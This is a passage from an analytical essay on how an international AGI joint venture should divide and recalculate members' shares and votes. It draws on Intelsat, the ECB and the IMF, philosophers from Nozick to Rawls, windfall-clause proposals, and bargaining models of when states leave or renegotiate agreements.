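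The United States signed anyway. Forethought's history suggests it did so because it wanted a worldwide system that would win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing one would have undermined that aim. It also needed other governments to build ground stations or let American companies build them. Intelsat therefore shows that a leading state can give up a majority it has the power to keep, but it is evidence only for cases where that state needs its partners' cooperation.

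### Shares that followed use after 1973

Under the new terms, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), Intelsat recalculated shares every year on 1 March. Each member's share equalled its share of total satellite use, measured by the charges the member owed over the previous six months. A country responsible for 5% of the charges would own 5% of the system and supply 5% of new capital. Members with little or no traffic kept a minimum share of 0.05%.

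After each recalculation, members whose shares had risen also paid those whose shares had fallen, based on a set valuation of the system. A member whose use grew therefore had to pay for a larger share. A member that didn't want to invest more could ask to keep its old share, provided others were willing to take larger ones.

The treaty limited any one governor to 40% of the votes on Intelsat's board and divided the excess equally among the other governors. If the American share had been 50%, for example, 19 other governors would each have gained about half a percentage point of the vote. The cap didn't limit the American share of ownership or profits.

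Important proposals needed the support of governors with two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could still block most of them. But a proposal also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their shares, so the smaller members could overrule the United States if they were nearly unanimous.

By 1996 the cap no longer mattered. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that COMSAT, which held the American stake, had 19% of Intelsat. That was still the largest share of any member. The decline wasn't steady. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* describes a year in which COMSAT's stake rose by about two points because of its use and investment.

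The American share of Intelsat fell by 42 percentage points from 1964 to 1996, an average of 1.3 points a year. Part of the fall came from replacing the original formula for dividing shares and from admitting new members, whose traffic increased the total. Membership grew from 19 countries to 109 by 1983. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, partly because competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had made a joint system less useful to rich countries.

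Intelsat's key, which was based on use, reduced American ownership because satellites spread telephone service to countries that had previously had little of it, and their use grew faster than America's. Nothing in the rule guaranteed that result. The same kind of key might have the opposite effect in an AI venture. If the leading state's companies ran most of the world's AI, they would also be the venture's heaviest users, and that state's share would grow.

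### The deadline in MacAskill's draft

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought borrows the idea of temporary terms. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had been developed.

| | Intelsat's temporary terms | MacAskill's draft |
|---|---|---|
| American share | 61.0%, and at least 50.6% after new members join | 52% |
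| Target for permanent terms | 1 January 1970 | Five years after AGI, or 2045 if sooner |
| If members miss the target | Temporary terms stay in force | Not stated |
| Approval of new terms | Two thirds of states, with two thirds of the shares | Two thirds of votes and of founders, if it counts as an amendment |
| Conditions on new terms | Must protect investments and give every member a say | None |

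The most important gap in the draft is the lack of a rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the temporary terms continued, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing every proposal. If they lapsed, members would have to settle who owned the models and data centres, with half of the venture's computing power already on American territory. Neither outcome is neutral, so the draft would need to specify one.

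The timing is also riskier than Intelsat's. Intelsat's members began their talks in 1969 and took four years to bring new terms into force. To meet the deadline, equally long talks about an AI venture would have to begin within a year of AGI, when members might still be arguing about whether AGI had arrived. At the growth rates that some economists associate with full automation, the leading economy could be several times larger by the end of the talks.

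### What makes a recalculation work

Both automatic systems made it hard for a losing member to stop a change. Italy couldn't veto its smaller share of the ECB, and COMSAT couldn't veto a fall in its share after a year of low traffic, because both had accepted the rule in advance. The IMF and the World Bank publish similar calculations, but let the countries that would lose share vote on whether to apply them.

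The automatic systems also reduced the harm to members whose shares shrank. The ECB's shares carry no votes on interest rates, Intelsat limited the votes of its largest member, and both paid members for the shares they gave up. At the IMF, a smaller share means fewer votes and less access to loans, and the United States could lose its veto.

This makes it difficult to tell how much of the difference comes from the rules. Governments may accept automatic recalculation only where they care little about the shares, and insist on a veto where they care more. If so, writing the ECB's rule into an AI treaty might discourage the leading states from signing. Intelsat is the best evidence against this explanation, because its shares carried votes, profits and a duty to invest, and its members still let them change every year. But it is only one case, and the United States had strong diplomatic reasons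 for wanting it to succeed.

For an AI treaty, reviewing shares every five years, with a high threshold for changing them, would probably work much like fixing them. Reviews might produce small changes when the venture needed money from members with growing economies, but they probably wouldn't keep shares in line with the founders' economies.

### Would these rules cope with fast growth?

The ECB has experience only with small changes in shares. In the example with three members, A's economy grows by 10% a year and its calculated share rises from 30% to 37.7% in the first five years. Recalculating shares every five years would therefore shift 7.7% of the venture to A at the first recalculation, about six times as much as the ECB moved in 2024. Giving population half of the weight, as the ECB does, would reduce the shift to 3.9 percentage points, because populations in the example stay constant.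 That would still be more than five times Italy's loss.

Intelsat coped with changes closer to this speed. The American share fell by 1.3 points a year, while A's share in the example rises by about 33 points over twenty years, or 1.6 a year. But Intelsat's annual changes spread ownership among more countries, whereas A's growth would concentrate it in one. B and C would have to keep accepting a rule that reduced their influence, and none of these four bodies provides a comparable case.

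Ratification delays would matter much more if economies grew faster. The IMF's 2010 reform took five years to come into force, which was tolerable when the fastest-growing large economies grew by less than 10% a year. At Hanson's 45% a year, an economy would grow more than sixfold in that time, so the new shares would be based on data from when it was much smaller.

If the three members adopted the IMF's 85% rule instead, B and C could each block A's increase after five years, and again at any later review in which they still had more than 15% of the votes. Locking in shares this way has mostly protected rich countries against a growing China at the IMF, but in the AI venture it would protect the poorer members against a rich one that was growing faster. The rule can therefore preserve or reduce inequality, depending on which members are growing.

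## Is it fairer to fix shares at founding or to recalculate them?

Even if every founder accepts the key as fair when it signs the treaty, the members still have to decide whether shares should stay the same as their economies change. Fixed shares have the better case for claims on profit, because they protect the money members risked and partly insure them against falling behind. The case for recalculation is stronger for votes. Neither argument gives much support to a GDP key, however. Shifting profits towards the members that lose from AI would provide better insurance, and counting people or stakes instead of output would provide fairer representation.

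### What members are owed for founding the venture

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for leaving holdings alone in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from someone who gave or sold it freely. He contrasted this with patterned principles, which require holdings to match some characteristic, such as need or merit. In his example, a society starts with a distribution that everyone considers fair, and then a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, which breaks the pattern although nobody has done anything wrong. To maintain the pattern, the state would have to keep interfering with how people use their property.

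Recalculating shares by GDP imposes a pattern in Nozick's sense. To keep shares in line with GDP, the venture has to take part of the stake of a member that has broken no rule and give it to a member whose economy has grown.

The complaint against recalculation is most serious where the founders took a risk. Suppose the members invest a total of 100 in a venture that has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth 1,000 and is otherwise worthless. Member C pays 25 for a quarter of it, which is a fair bet because a one-in-ten chance of 250 is worth 25. But if C knows that a recalculation will cut its share to 12% once the venture succeeds, the bet is worth only 12, and C would be foolish to pay 25.

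However, Nozick's principle protects whatever the members agreed to. If the treaty contains a recalculation clause, C owned a quarter of the venture only until the next recalculation, and it accepted that change as freely as the fans bought their tickets. So the argument counts heavily against imposing recalculation on members that signed up for fixed shares, but it doesn't show which treaty founders should sign.

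Compensation also answers much of the complaint. If A pays C the current value of the 13 percentage points, as Intelsat members did when their shares grew, C ends up with 130 in cash and shares worth 120. It keeps its full reward for the early risk and gives up only the chance of further gains on the points it sold. Founders are therefore owed the value of their stake, but their percentage can change if somebody compensates them.

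Members of an AI venture would give up more than money. In the draft treaty that MacAskill published with Forethought, they promise not to train very large models outside the project without its permission. A country that couldn't have built a leading model in 2027 might be able to by 2040, and would then be giving up much more by keeping that promise than it did at founding. This supports some recalculation, but it would have to be based on what each state could have built by itself, which nobody can measure well.

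Countries that pay nothing may bear some of the risk too. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) object to AI profits going to very few owners, partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk". If bearing risk earns a share, countries outside the venture also have a claim. MacAskill's 10% for countries in good standing partly meets that claim.

### Do fixed shares help states plan?

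Jeremy Bentham thought the law's main task was to make expectations secure, because people plan their lives around what they expect to keep. A government might likewise borrow for thirty years against its dividends, or build a power station to supply the venture. If it has counted on a quarter of the profits and gets an eighth, it may have to cut pensions or default.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people's legitimate expectations are the ones that public rules have led them to form. Members of a venture with automatic recalculation would expect their shares to change, so they couldn't claim to have been misled. Expectations are a good reason not to change the rule partway through, whichever rule the founders chose.

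But a known formula helps governments plan only if they can predict the data. In the example with three members, C's share after twenty years is 22% if A grows by 3% a year, but 3% if A grows by 20% a year. No finance ministry could budget for a range that wide. Italy's can budget much more easily for its share under the ECB's key, which changed by less than one percentage point in 2024.

Fixed percentages also give C only limited security. They set C's portion of each capital call, but not the size of the call or C's income when it comes. A quarter of the bill might be easy for C to pay at founding but ruinous after its exports collapse.

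International law would probably not help C much in that case. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The founders of an AI venture could hardly claim to be surprised that AI changed their economies, so the treaty would have to provide for any relief from the start.

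### A fixed share as partial insurance

The insurance argument assumes that states don't yet know how AI will affect them. Suppose two states have the same GDP when they found a venture, so a GDP key gives each half the shares. Later, one state will earn 400 and the other 100, and each is equally likely to be the one that earns 400. The venture will earn 100.

Assume also that every doubling of income is worth the same to a state, whether from 100 to 200 or from 200 to 400, which economists call logarithmic utility. A state's expected utility is then half the logarithm of its income if it wins plus half the logarithm of its income if it loses. That equals half the logarithm of the product of the two incomes, so both states should prefer the rule with the highest product.

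| Rule | Winner's income | Loser's income | Product | Certain income worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No venture | 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 200 |
| Recalculated GDP key | 480 | 120 | 57,600 | 240 |
| Equal shares, fixed at founding | 450 | 150 | 67,500 | 260 |
| All profits to the loser | 400 | 200 | 80,000 | 283 |

Average income is 300 under all three keys, but fixing the shares is worth about 20 more to each state than recalculating them by GDP, because it moves money from an outcome in which the state is rich to one in which it is poor. Giving all the profits to the loser moves more money in the same direction and is worth another 23. Any state that dislikes risk at all would rank the three keys in the same order, even if its utility isn't logarithmic.

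A fixed share is therefore weak insurance. Fire insurance pays only the owner whose house has burned down, whereas a fixed share pays both states equally. The insurance argument counts against the GDP key, but it also counts against fixed shares, since the best insurance would be a key that raises a state's share when its relative GDP falls.

Philosophers have used this kind of choice as a test of fairness. John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a fair arrangement is the one a person would choose with an equal chance of being in anyone's position. Rawls rejected the equal chances and put the choosers behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know neither their position nor the odds. He thought they would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is best. In this example, Harsanyi and Rawls would rank the keys in the same order. The loser gets 120 under the GDP key, 150 under fixed shares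 and 200 if it receives all the profits.

In *What is Equality?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin asked how much insurance people would buy if they all had the same wealth and the same risk of bad luck, and suggested setting taxes and benefits to match. He expected them to buy only moderate cover, because with very generous cover, lucky people would have to work mainly to pay their premiums.

Giving the loser everything would create a similar problem. If the two states earned 251 and 249, the second would receive the full 100 and finish with 349. A government that expected a close result could therefore gain by slowing its economy slightly or understating its output. Fixed shares avoid this incentive, and a key that moved only gradually towards the loser would reduce it.

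The ranking also changes when the venture collects money instead of paying it out. Suppose it needs 100 from its members. A GDP key leaves the winner with 320 and the loser with 80, a product of 25,600. Equal fixed shares leave them with 350 and 50, a product of 17,500. The product is highest, at 30,000, when the winner pays the full 100. A state that wanted insurance would therefore choose fixed shares for dividends and a GDP key for capital calls. The winner might well refuse that combination, since it would pay 80% of the capital for half of the profits.

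### When the likely winner knows who it is

Insurance appeals to both states only while either could lose. As a state's estimate of its own chance of winning rises above 50%, it becomes less interested in insurance. With the same incomes as above, it prefers giving all the profits to the loser if it puts its chance below 71%, equal fixed shares from 71% to 78%, and the GDP key above 78%.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If the odds are even, each country should value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer a guaranteed 5,000 each. An even split remains better for both until one country's chance of winning reaches about 92%. This threshold is higher than 78% because the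 loser would have almost nothing, so even a small chance of losing matters a great deal.

States with unequal odds can still agree to fix shares, but on different terms than if their odds were equal. In the two-state example, a state with a 90% chance of winning can expect an average share of 74% if shares are recalculated under the GDP key, but it would be just as happy with a guaranteed 64%. The other state would accept any fixed share above 22%. Both would therefore do better with a fixed split that gave the favourite between 64% and 78% than with recalculation.

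The United States has reason to expect the largest gains from AI, because it has most of the known AI computing capacity and participants in the IMF's workshop predicted that it would gain more than any other country. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, so the benefits would probably go to a very narrow part of the world's population.

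A country can lead in AI without increasing its share of measured GDP, though, and its share under the key rises only if its GDP share does. Its companies' profits can be recorded in Ireland, and a shortage of chips or energy can enrich the countries that sell them. An American government could be confident about American technology and still be unsure what share a GDP key would give it in twenty years.

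The prospects of the smaller founders in MacAskill's plan are even less certain. South Korea and the Netherlands might do much better than Germany or New Zealand because they make chips or chipmaking equipment, or much worse if the building boom ends. The smaller founders could insure one another by fixing how they divide their joint 15%, even if the United States refused to take part in that arrangement.

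Rawls might say that a fair procedure should exclude a state's knowledge of its own good prospects, so the favourite's reluctance to insure would not make insurance unfair. But that reluctance does matter to whether the favourite is obliged to insure. Dworkin, writing about Rawls, imagined a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, if A would have agreed to insure in 2030 but nobody asked, it would not be bound to do so in 2040. The insurance binds the members only if they sign it while they are still uncertain.

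### Agreeing before the gains arrive

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) made the case to AI companies for signing an early promise to donate part of any windfall, meaning profits of around 1% of world output or more. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

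"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, and would owe $488 billion. Suppose that in 2019 the company had a 1% chance of reaching this level, and would then owe the same amount every year forever. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs it about $650 million, only about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away in cash that year.

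The price rises very quickly as the profits come closer. By the same method, the promise would cost a company with an even chance of earning those profits from next year onwards about $2.2 trillion, roughly 3,400 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regard their project as urgent. They also expect parties to negotiate better decisions in calm circumstances than after some have become much richer and others resentful.

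Early signing also affects how to judge the result. In the shorter 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at just $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That pay would be absurd if judged by the outcome, but it was reasonable given what anyone could expect in 2005. By the same standard, a fixed share that turns out very well for C isn't unfair to A if the terms were fair when both signed.

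The main objection is that no company likely to win would sign. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that such a company couldn't count on keeping everything. If AI caused mass unemployment and made a few owners immensely rich, governments might tax the company heavily or seize its assets, and a voluntary promise would at least earn it goodwill. This answer is weaker for states, because B and C have no power to tax A.

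Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found another reason for a leader to sign. In their model, companies race to build transformative AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. An unsafe winner may cause a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. With two companies of randomly chosen ability and middling rivalry, their formula gives a 23% risk of disaster. A windfall clause makes winning less important, so the companies take more care. If they consider donating the windfall no more than 40% as bad as a disaster, both do better by pledging all of it in advance, and the risk falls to zero.

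A company that knows it is ahead often still gains from sharing the prize, because it can then slow down without losing the race. In the model, a leader that might still cause a disaster always gains from some version of the clause if it considers donating the money no more than half as bad as a disaster. A leader that considers donating worse than that may have nothing to gain, and one that is already certain to avoid disaster gains nothing.

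This helps explain why a leading state might found a joint venture, but it is less useful for deciding how to divide the shares. Members of the venture MacAskill proposes would develop their most advanced models together, so there would be little racing left for fixed shares to prevent. Recalculating shares by GDP could bring some racing back, since each member would want to deploy AI at home faster than its partners to gain a larger share.

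Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the clause acts too late, because it takes effect only when a company already has enough economic power to evade or ignore it. They also say that a company with profits of 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. The correct figure is about 18%, since the schedule sets the donation at 1.81% of world output, but the error doesn't affect their point about timing.

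Huang and Manning would rather spread opportunity and ownership before wealth becomes concentrated, for example by giving more people an economic share in AI companies. A founding share in a joint venture does something similar for states, because C owns its part from the first day and doesn't have to wait for A to become rich and then choose to share.

C also needs control over its own dividends. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* criticises a version of the windfall clause in which the winning company's chief executive decides how to spend the windfall, because that makes winning more valuable. If A could decide how C spent its share of the profits, C's insurance would be worth less and A's prize would be larger.

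The drawback of signing early is that the founders know least about the world they are trying to regulate. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* accepts this drawback, on the grounds that deals made under shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. It also recommends a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them.

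### May founders bind later generations?

Many people who live under the treaty will have had no part in making it. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and he concluded that no constitution, law or public debt should last longer than that. On this view, founders who fix shares in 2030 have no right to decide who owns the venture in 2060.

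Madison replied the following February that some debts pay for improvements that benefit later generations, so it may be fair to ask those generations to help repay them. He also warned that if all laws lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached and people would have less reason to work and invest. Both points apply to an AI venture. Its models and data centres could benefit people not yet born, and C would hesitate to pay for them if its ownership expired after nineteen years.

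Automatic recalculation doesn't solve Jefferson's problem either, because the formula would also come from the founders. IMF members are still arguing over a formula they adopted in 2008. Later generations are freer if they get a regular chance to renegotiate the rule, whether it fixes shares or recalculates them. MacAskill's plan is meant to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and its deadline for permanent arrangements would provide one chance to renegotiate. Once those arrangements were in force, Jefferson's objection would apply to them too.

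Jefferson's timetable is also largely unrelated to economic change. If A's economy grew by 10% a year, the GDP key would give A more than half of the votes in year 13, when most of the adults who had approved the treaty would still be alive. If growth were ordinary, the old shares might still suit a new generation well enough.

### Old inequalities and present stakes

Fixing shares by members' output at founding preserves the inequalities of that year. Some of those inequalities come from conquest and colonial rule. Even Nozick, who opposed distributing wealth to fit a pattern, thought that past injustices should be rectified. If C was poor in 2030 partly because another member had taken its wealth, a permanent share based on its output that year would prolong the injustice.

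However, recalculating by GDP would help C only if C was catching up. If AI made A grow fastest, A would gain share on top of its old advantage, while keeping the founding shares would have an equalising effect. The history of C's poverty is a good reason to give C more at the start, or to recalculate in its favour later, but not to recalculate by GDP regardless of who gains.

The case for recalculation is stronger where shares carry votes. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled against Alabama's legislature, whose districts were still based on the 1900 census. The districts had become unfair because the legislature left them unchanged as people moved, until about a quarter of the population could elect a majority in either house. The court required districts of roughly equal population and indicated that states should redraw them at least every ten years.

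The same could happen in a venture that decided how to deploy powerful AI. Fixed votes that matched its members' populations well at founding might match them badly forty years later. But this comparison supports a key based on population rather than GDP. In the three-member example, A has 5% of the people throughout, yet the GDP key would raise its votes from 30% to 63% over twenty years.

Votes might instead follow what members have at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be in proportion to how much it affects them. After twenty years on founding shares, the venture's profits equal 22% of C's income and 5% of A's, so C's budget depends on them far more. A's government could answer that if it supplied most of the new capital, it should have most of the say in how that money was spent. C would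 gain votes if they followed population or dependence on profits, and A would gain votes if they followed payments. A treaty that promised only to keep votes "up to date" would leave the members to argue over which measure to use.

Recalculating shares among the founders would also do little for anybody else. MacAskill admits that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control of AGI. If nine rich countries re-divided their 67% every year, most of humanity would still have very few votes.

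### Should growth that the venture causes count?

A's best argument for a larger share is that it earned its growth. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined two countries that begin equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the first country to benefit the second. Similarly, A might have made far better use of the same models because it built power stations, trained its workers and reformed its laws while B and C did nothing.

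But A already keeps the extra output. If it grows 10% a year instead of 3%, it produces $20.2 trillion in year 20 instead of $5.4 trillion, a gain of $14.8 trillion a year. In the earlier calculation, recalculating the key brings it another $1.06 trillion in profits. If the members refuse to recalculate, A loses only about 7% of the combined gain, so it still has a strong reason to build power stations. Under fixed shares, A gets no bonus for its growth, but it isn't taxed on it either.

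The case for the bonus is weaker still if A's growth came from the venture's models, which all three members paid for. If A then received part of C's share because of that growth, C would have helped fund the growth that reduced its own share. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues, as a reason for sharing profits widely, that generative AI draws much of its economic value from training data that people produced over centuries. This is as true of the venture's models as of a private company's.

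A could still gain a larger share by buying new shares at a fair price, which would not make C poorer, but growth alone involves no such payment.

To count only the growth that A achieved by its own efforts, the members would have to know how fast A would have grown without the venture, which no statistician can observe. A would credit its schools and power stations, C would credit the jointly owned models, and both would be partly right.

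The GDP key looks worst when the venture harms a member. Suppose its models make robots so cheap that factories leave C, and C's output falls from $2.5 trillion to $2 trillion while A and B stay at $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion. At the next recalculation, C's share drops from 25% to 21%. If the venture earns $1 trillion a year in profits, C, which helped to pay for it, loses about $39 billion a year of them on top of its lost output.

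## Would states keep to the key once AI has changed their bargaining power?

A state that AI has made much stronger will probably keep to a fixed key only if it would lose a great deal by leaving. Recalculating the shares to match its new strength removes its reason to leave, but partners who foresee this may refuse to join. Safeguards can ease this conflict, though several weaken as the strong state depends less on the others.

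### When would a member rather leave?

Call a member's share s and the value of the whole venture V. If L is everything the member would lose by leaving apart from the share itself, such as trade and chip supplies, and W is what it could get alone, the member stays as long as

s × V + L ≥ W

Suppose the venture is worth $10 trillion and state A holds 30% of it, or $3 trillion. At founding, A could get $2.5 trillion from a national project, so it would stay even if leaving were free. Ten years later, AI has strengthened A's own companies, and A could get $4 trillion alone, or 40% of the venture's value. Its share is still worth $3 trillion, so it stays only if leaving would cost at least $1 trillion.

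The table compares the fixed share with the 46% that A would hold after ten years under the GDP key in the earlier example.

| What A could get alone | Exit cost needed, fixed 30% share | Exit cost needed, recalculated 46% share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the venture's value | none | none |
| 40% | $1 trillion | none |
| 50% | $2 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 60% | $3 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

These amounts grow with the venture's value. If it were worth $20 trillion, they would all double, so a fine fixed at founding would be a much weaker deterrent. The GDP key also helps keep A in the venture only to the extent that A's GDP keeps up with what A could do alone. A member with a fifth of the output and the best AI laboratory might still want to leave.

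A might be able to get a larger share without leaving. Suppose B and C could make only $3.5 trillion without A. They hold $7 trillion under the old shares, so they would much rather give A another $1 trillion than lose half of what they have. They might have to give more, since any share for A between 40% and 65% is better for both sides than a breakup. If the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, A would get 52.5%. A fixed key could therefore be renegotiated under threat even if no member leaves.

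### Why lasting terms are hard to agree

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states that care about the future find agreements easier to keep but harder to reach. In his model, two states first choose between two possible deals, and each holds out for a different one until one side gives in. Either state could then gain for a while by cheating, but once the other notices, they stop cooperating for good.

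If the states don't settle at once, the average delay is

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the first state's shares under the two deals, and r is the yearly rate at which both states discount the future. The costs c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses in a year without a deal, as a fraction of the yearly benefits of cooperation. Suppose A wants 60%, its partner offers 40%, and each loses a tenth of the yearly benefits for each year of delay. They take two years on average to agree if they discount the future at 10% a year, and ten years if they discount it at 2%.

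Fearon finds that states agree sooner on shorter deals. This suggests that founders would fight harder over permanent shares than over temporary ones, which fits how quickly Intelsat's founders agreed on interim terms. Recalculating shares automatically may not make agreement easier, because members could fight just as hard over a permanent formula.

The model only partly fits an AI venture. Fearon stresses that real states can usually offer compromises. If they also know each other's position, standard bargaining models predict agreement without delay, but the theory makes no clear prediction when they are uncertain. Members can divide shares down to a fraction of a percent, so a long standoff seems more likely over something hard to split, such as a veto.

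Fearon also assumes that both states lose if cooperation ends, but AI could make that false for A. Suppose A gets 30% of the yearly benefits, but a secret national project would bring it the equivalent of 120% a year until the others noticed and cooperation ended. If A discounts the future at 10% a year and would then have a net loss equal to 10% of the benefits each year, it gains by cheating only if the project stays hidden for more than 3.7 years. If A could instead earn 20% a year alone, the others would have to detect the project within about a year to deter it. If A could earn 30% alone, the same as its share, it would gain by cheating however quickly they noticed.

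### Why a rising state can't reassure its partners

In Fearon's model the states' strength never changes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks what happens when it does. He makes four assumptions:

- The states can't bind themselves to future divisions of the benefits.
- Each can use force or some other form of power to secure a part of the benefits.
- Using that power destroys some of them.
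- The amount each state could secure changes over time.

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down if one state's power grows from one period to the next by more than the states would save by avoiding conflict. The state that expects to become weaker starts the conflict.

Suppose breaking up the venture would destroy 20% of its value and the members would divide the rest according to their strength. Today A would get 30% of what remained, or 24% of the original value, and B and C would get 56%. Next year A will be strong enough to take 60% of the remainder, or 48% of the original. A can promise now to accept less, but B and C know that it could later demand 48% and get it, so they can count on at most 52% from then on. If they care about later years almost as much as this one, they do better by breaking up the venture now and taking 56%.

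In this example, a jump of more than 25 percentage points causes a breakup. If breaking up destroyed only 5% of the value, a jump of just over 5 points would be enough. The same total rise spread over many years need not cause a breakup, because each year's rise would be smaller than the loss from splitting up.

Economic growth alone would probably shift bargaining power too slowly to make states abandon the key. Even if a country that began with a quarter of world output grew at Hanson's 45% a year, its share would rise by only about 8 percentage points a year over the first five years. If bargaining strength followed output, a venture could survive that as long as a breakup destroyed more than about 8% of its value. A sudden technical lead is more dangerous. MacAskill, in his plan for Forethought, considers a scenario in which AI algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

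Powell's first assumption fits an AI venture well, since no world government could enforce the key. His third and fourth also seem reasonable. The second depends on whether a member could seize the data centres or models, and the founders have some control over that. Powell deliberately leaves uncertainty out of the model to isolate the commitment problem, but in reality B and C might not know how far ahead A was.

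Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. In an earlier model by Fearon, a state can give up territory bit by bit without war if each piece changes the balance of power only slightly. Fighting can start when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. Powell finds that this change has to be fairly large to cause war if war is destructive. In an AI venture, one more percentage point of profit would shift the balance only slightly, while sole possession of the newest model could shift it abruptly.

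### Renegotiating after members have learned more

Planned renegotiation looks like a natural answer to all this. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) shows why states might want it when they don't know how an agreement will divide the gains. According to a summary of the article, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), the model assumes that states dislike risk, care about the future, start with the same beliefs and revise them as results come in. It also assumes that states lose something by renegotiating or by breaking an agreement, and that no treaty can provide for every possible outcome.

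The two states choose between one long agreement and two shorter ones with a renegotiation in between. The more uncertain they are about who will gain, the more they prefer to renegotiate. They have less reason to renegotiate if they can't separate the agreement's effects from those of other events, because they learn little by waiting.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is her main case. The first American and Soviet proposals had no end date. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies insisted on the original 25-year limit because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies. Some of these fears, including one that the treaty would prevent European integration, proved groundless. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018)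 similarly argue that states renegotiate bilateral investment treaties after learning more about their legal and political consequences.

The founders of an AI venture would be uncertain about who will gain. But in Koremenos's model, states renegotiate based on what they have learned, and their bargaining power stays the same. Suppose two equally strong states each expect to gain 50 from an agreement, and one gains 70 while the other gains 30. Because they are still equally strong in the model, they can later agree to restore the equal split. If the extra gains came from AI, the first state might by then be much stronger and use the renegotiation to ask for 80. It could also be hard to tell whether the first state's growth came from the venture or from its private companies, so waiting before renegotiating would reveal less about who gains from the agreement.

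An agreement can also end because its parties learn whom it favours. In *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025) study agreements that any party may leave at any time and that favour one party, though nobody knows at first which. Each party has reason to stay while it hopes to be the favoured one, and to leave once it is convinced that it isn't. If the members of an AI venture learned quickly who was winning, the others could therefore leave sooner.

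### Can one key satisfy everyone at both dates?

Suppose almost all of the $10 trillion venture's value will come after A's rise. At founding, B and C make most of the chips and could together get $6.5 trillion without A. They join if they expect to receive at least that much, and with 70% of the shares they would expect $7 trillion.

Ten years later, A needs at least $4 trillion to stay. That leaves B and C with at most $6 trillion, and only $4.75 trillion if A demands half of the gain from staying together. They would have to accept, because their alternative has shrunk to $3.5 trillion. If they foresaw this at founding, they wouldn't join.

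An exit cost of $0.5 trillion makes possible a deal in which A gets 35% and the others get 65%. An exit cost of $1 trillion would keep A in at its original 30%. The exit cost only has to cover the difference between what A could earn alone and what its share is worth.

How serious the conflict is depends mainly on how well B and C could do without A at founding. If they could get only $2 trillion, they would join even on poor terms, and the key could follow bargaining power without driving them away. MacAskill thinks other countries may be in roughly that position, because the alternative to an international project could be an American one that shuts them out. But he also says they could put pressure on the United States by withholding chips and chipmaking machines, closing their markets to American AI, or building a rival programme. These threats are most effective before the allies sign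 an agreement that gives up their leverage.

### Paying early, and paying in money

A could compensate B and C before it becomes strong. In the example, they need $6.5 trillion and can count on only $4.75 trillion later, so A would have to pay them $1.75 trillion in advance. That is more than half of A's $3 trillion annual output at founding. A government would struggle to raise that much for profits that might never come. Powell's model has the same limit, since a state can't hand over more than it has at the time. Smaller early payments could still help if exit costs covered part of the difference.

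The members could also offer A money instead of extra votes. If A could get 40% by leaving, they could give it 40% of the profits and keep its votes at 30%. If the venture made $1 trillion a year in profit, this would cost B and C $100 billion a year. They would have good reason to keep paying as long as A could credibly threaten to leave. Extra votes would be riskier to give because A could use them to win further changes, such as a larger share of the computing power.

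Side payments work less well if A wants control rather than money. A government that believed the next model would decide its military security might refuse any sum if the other states could still delay that model.

### Spreading the data centres and splitting the models

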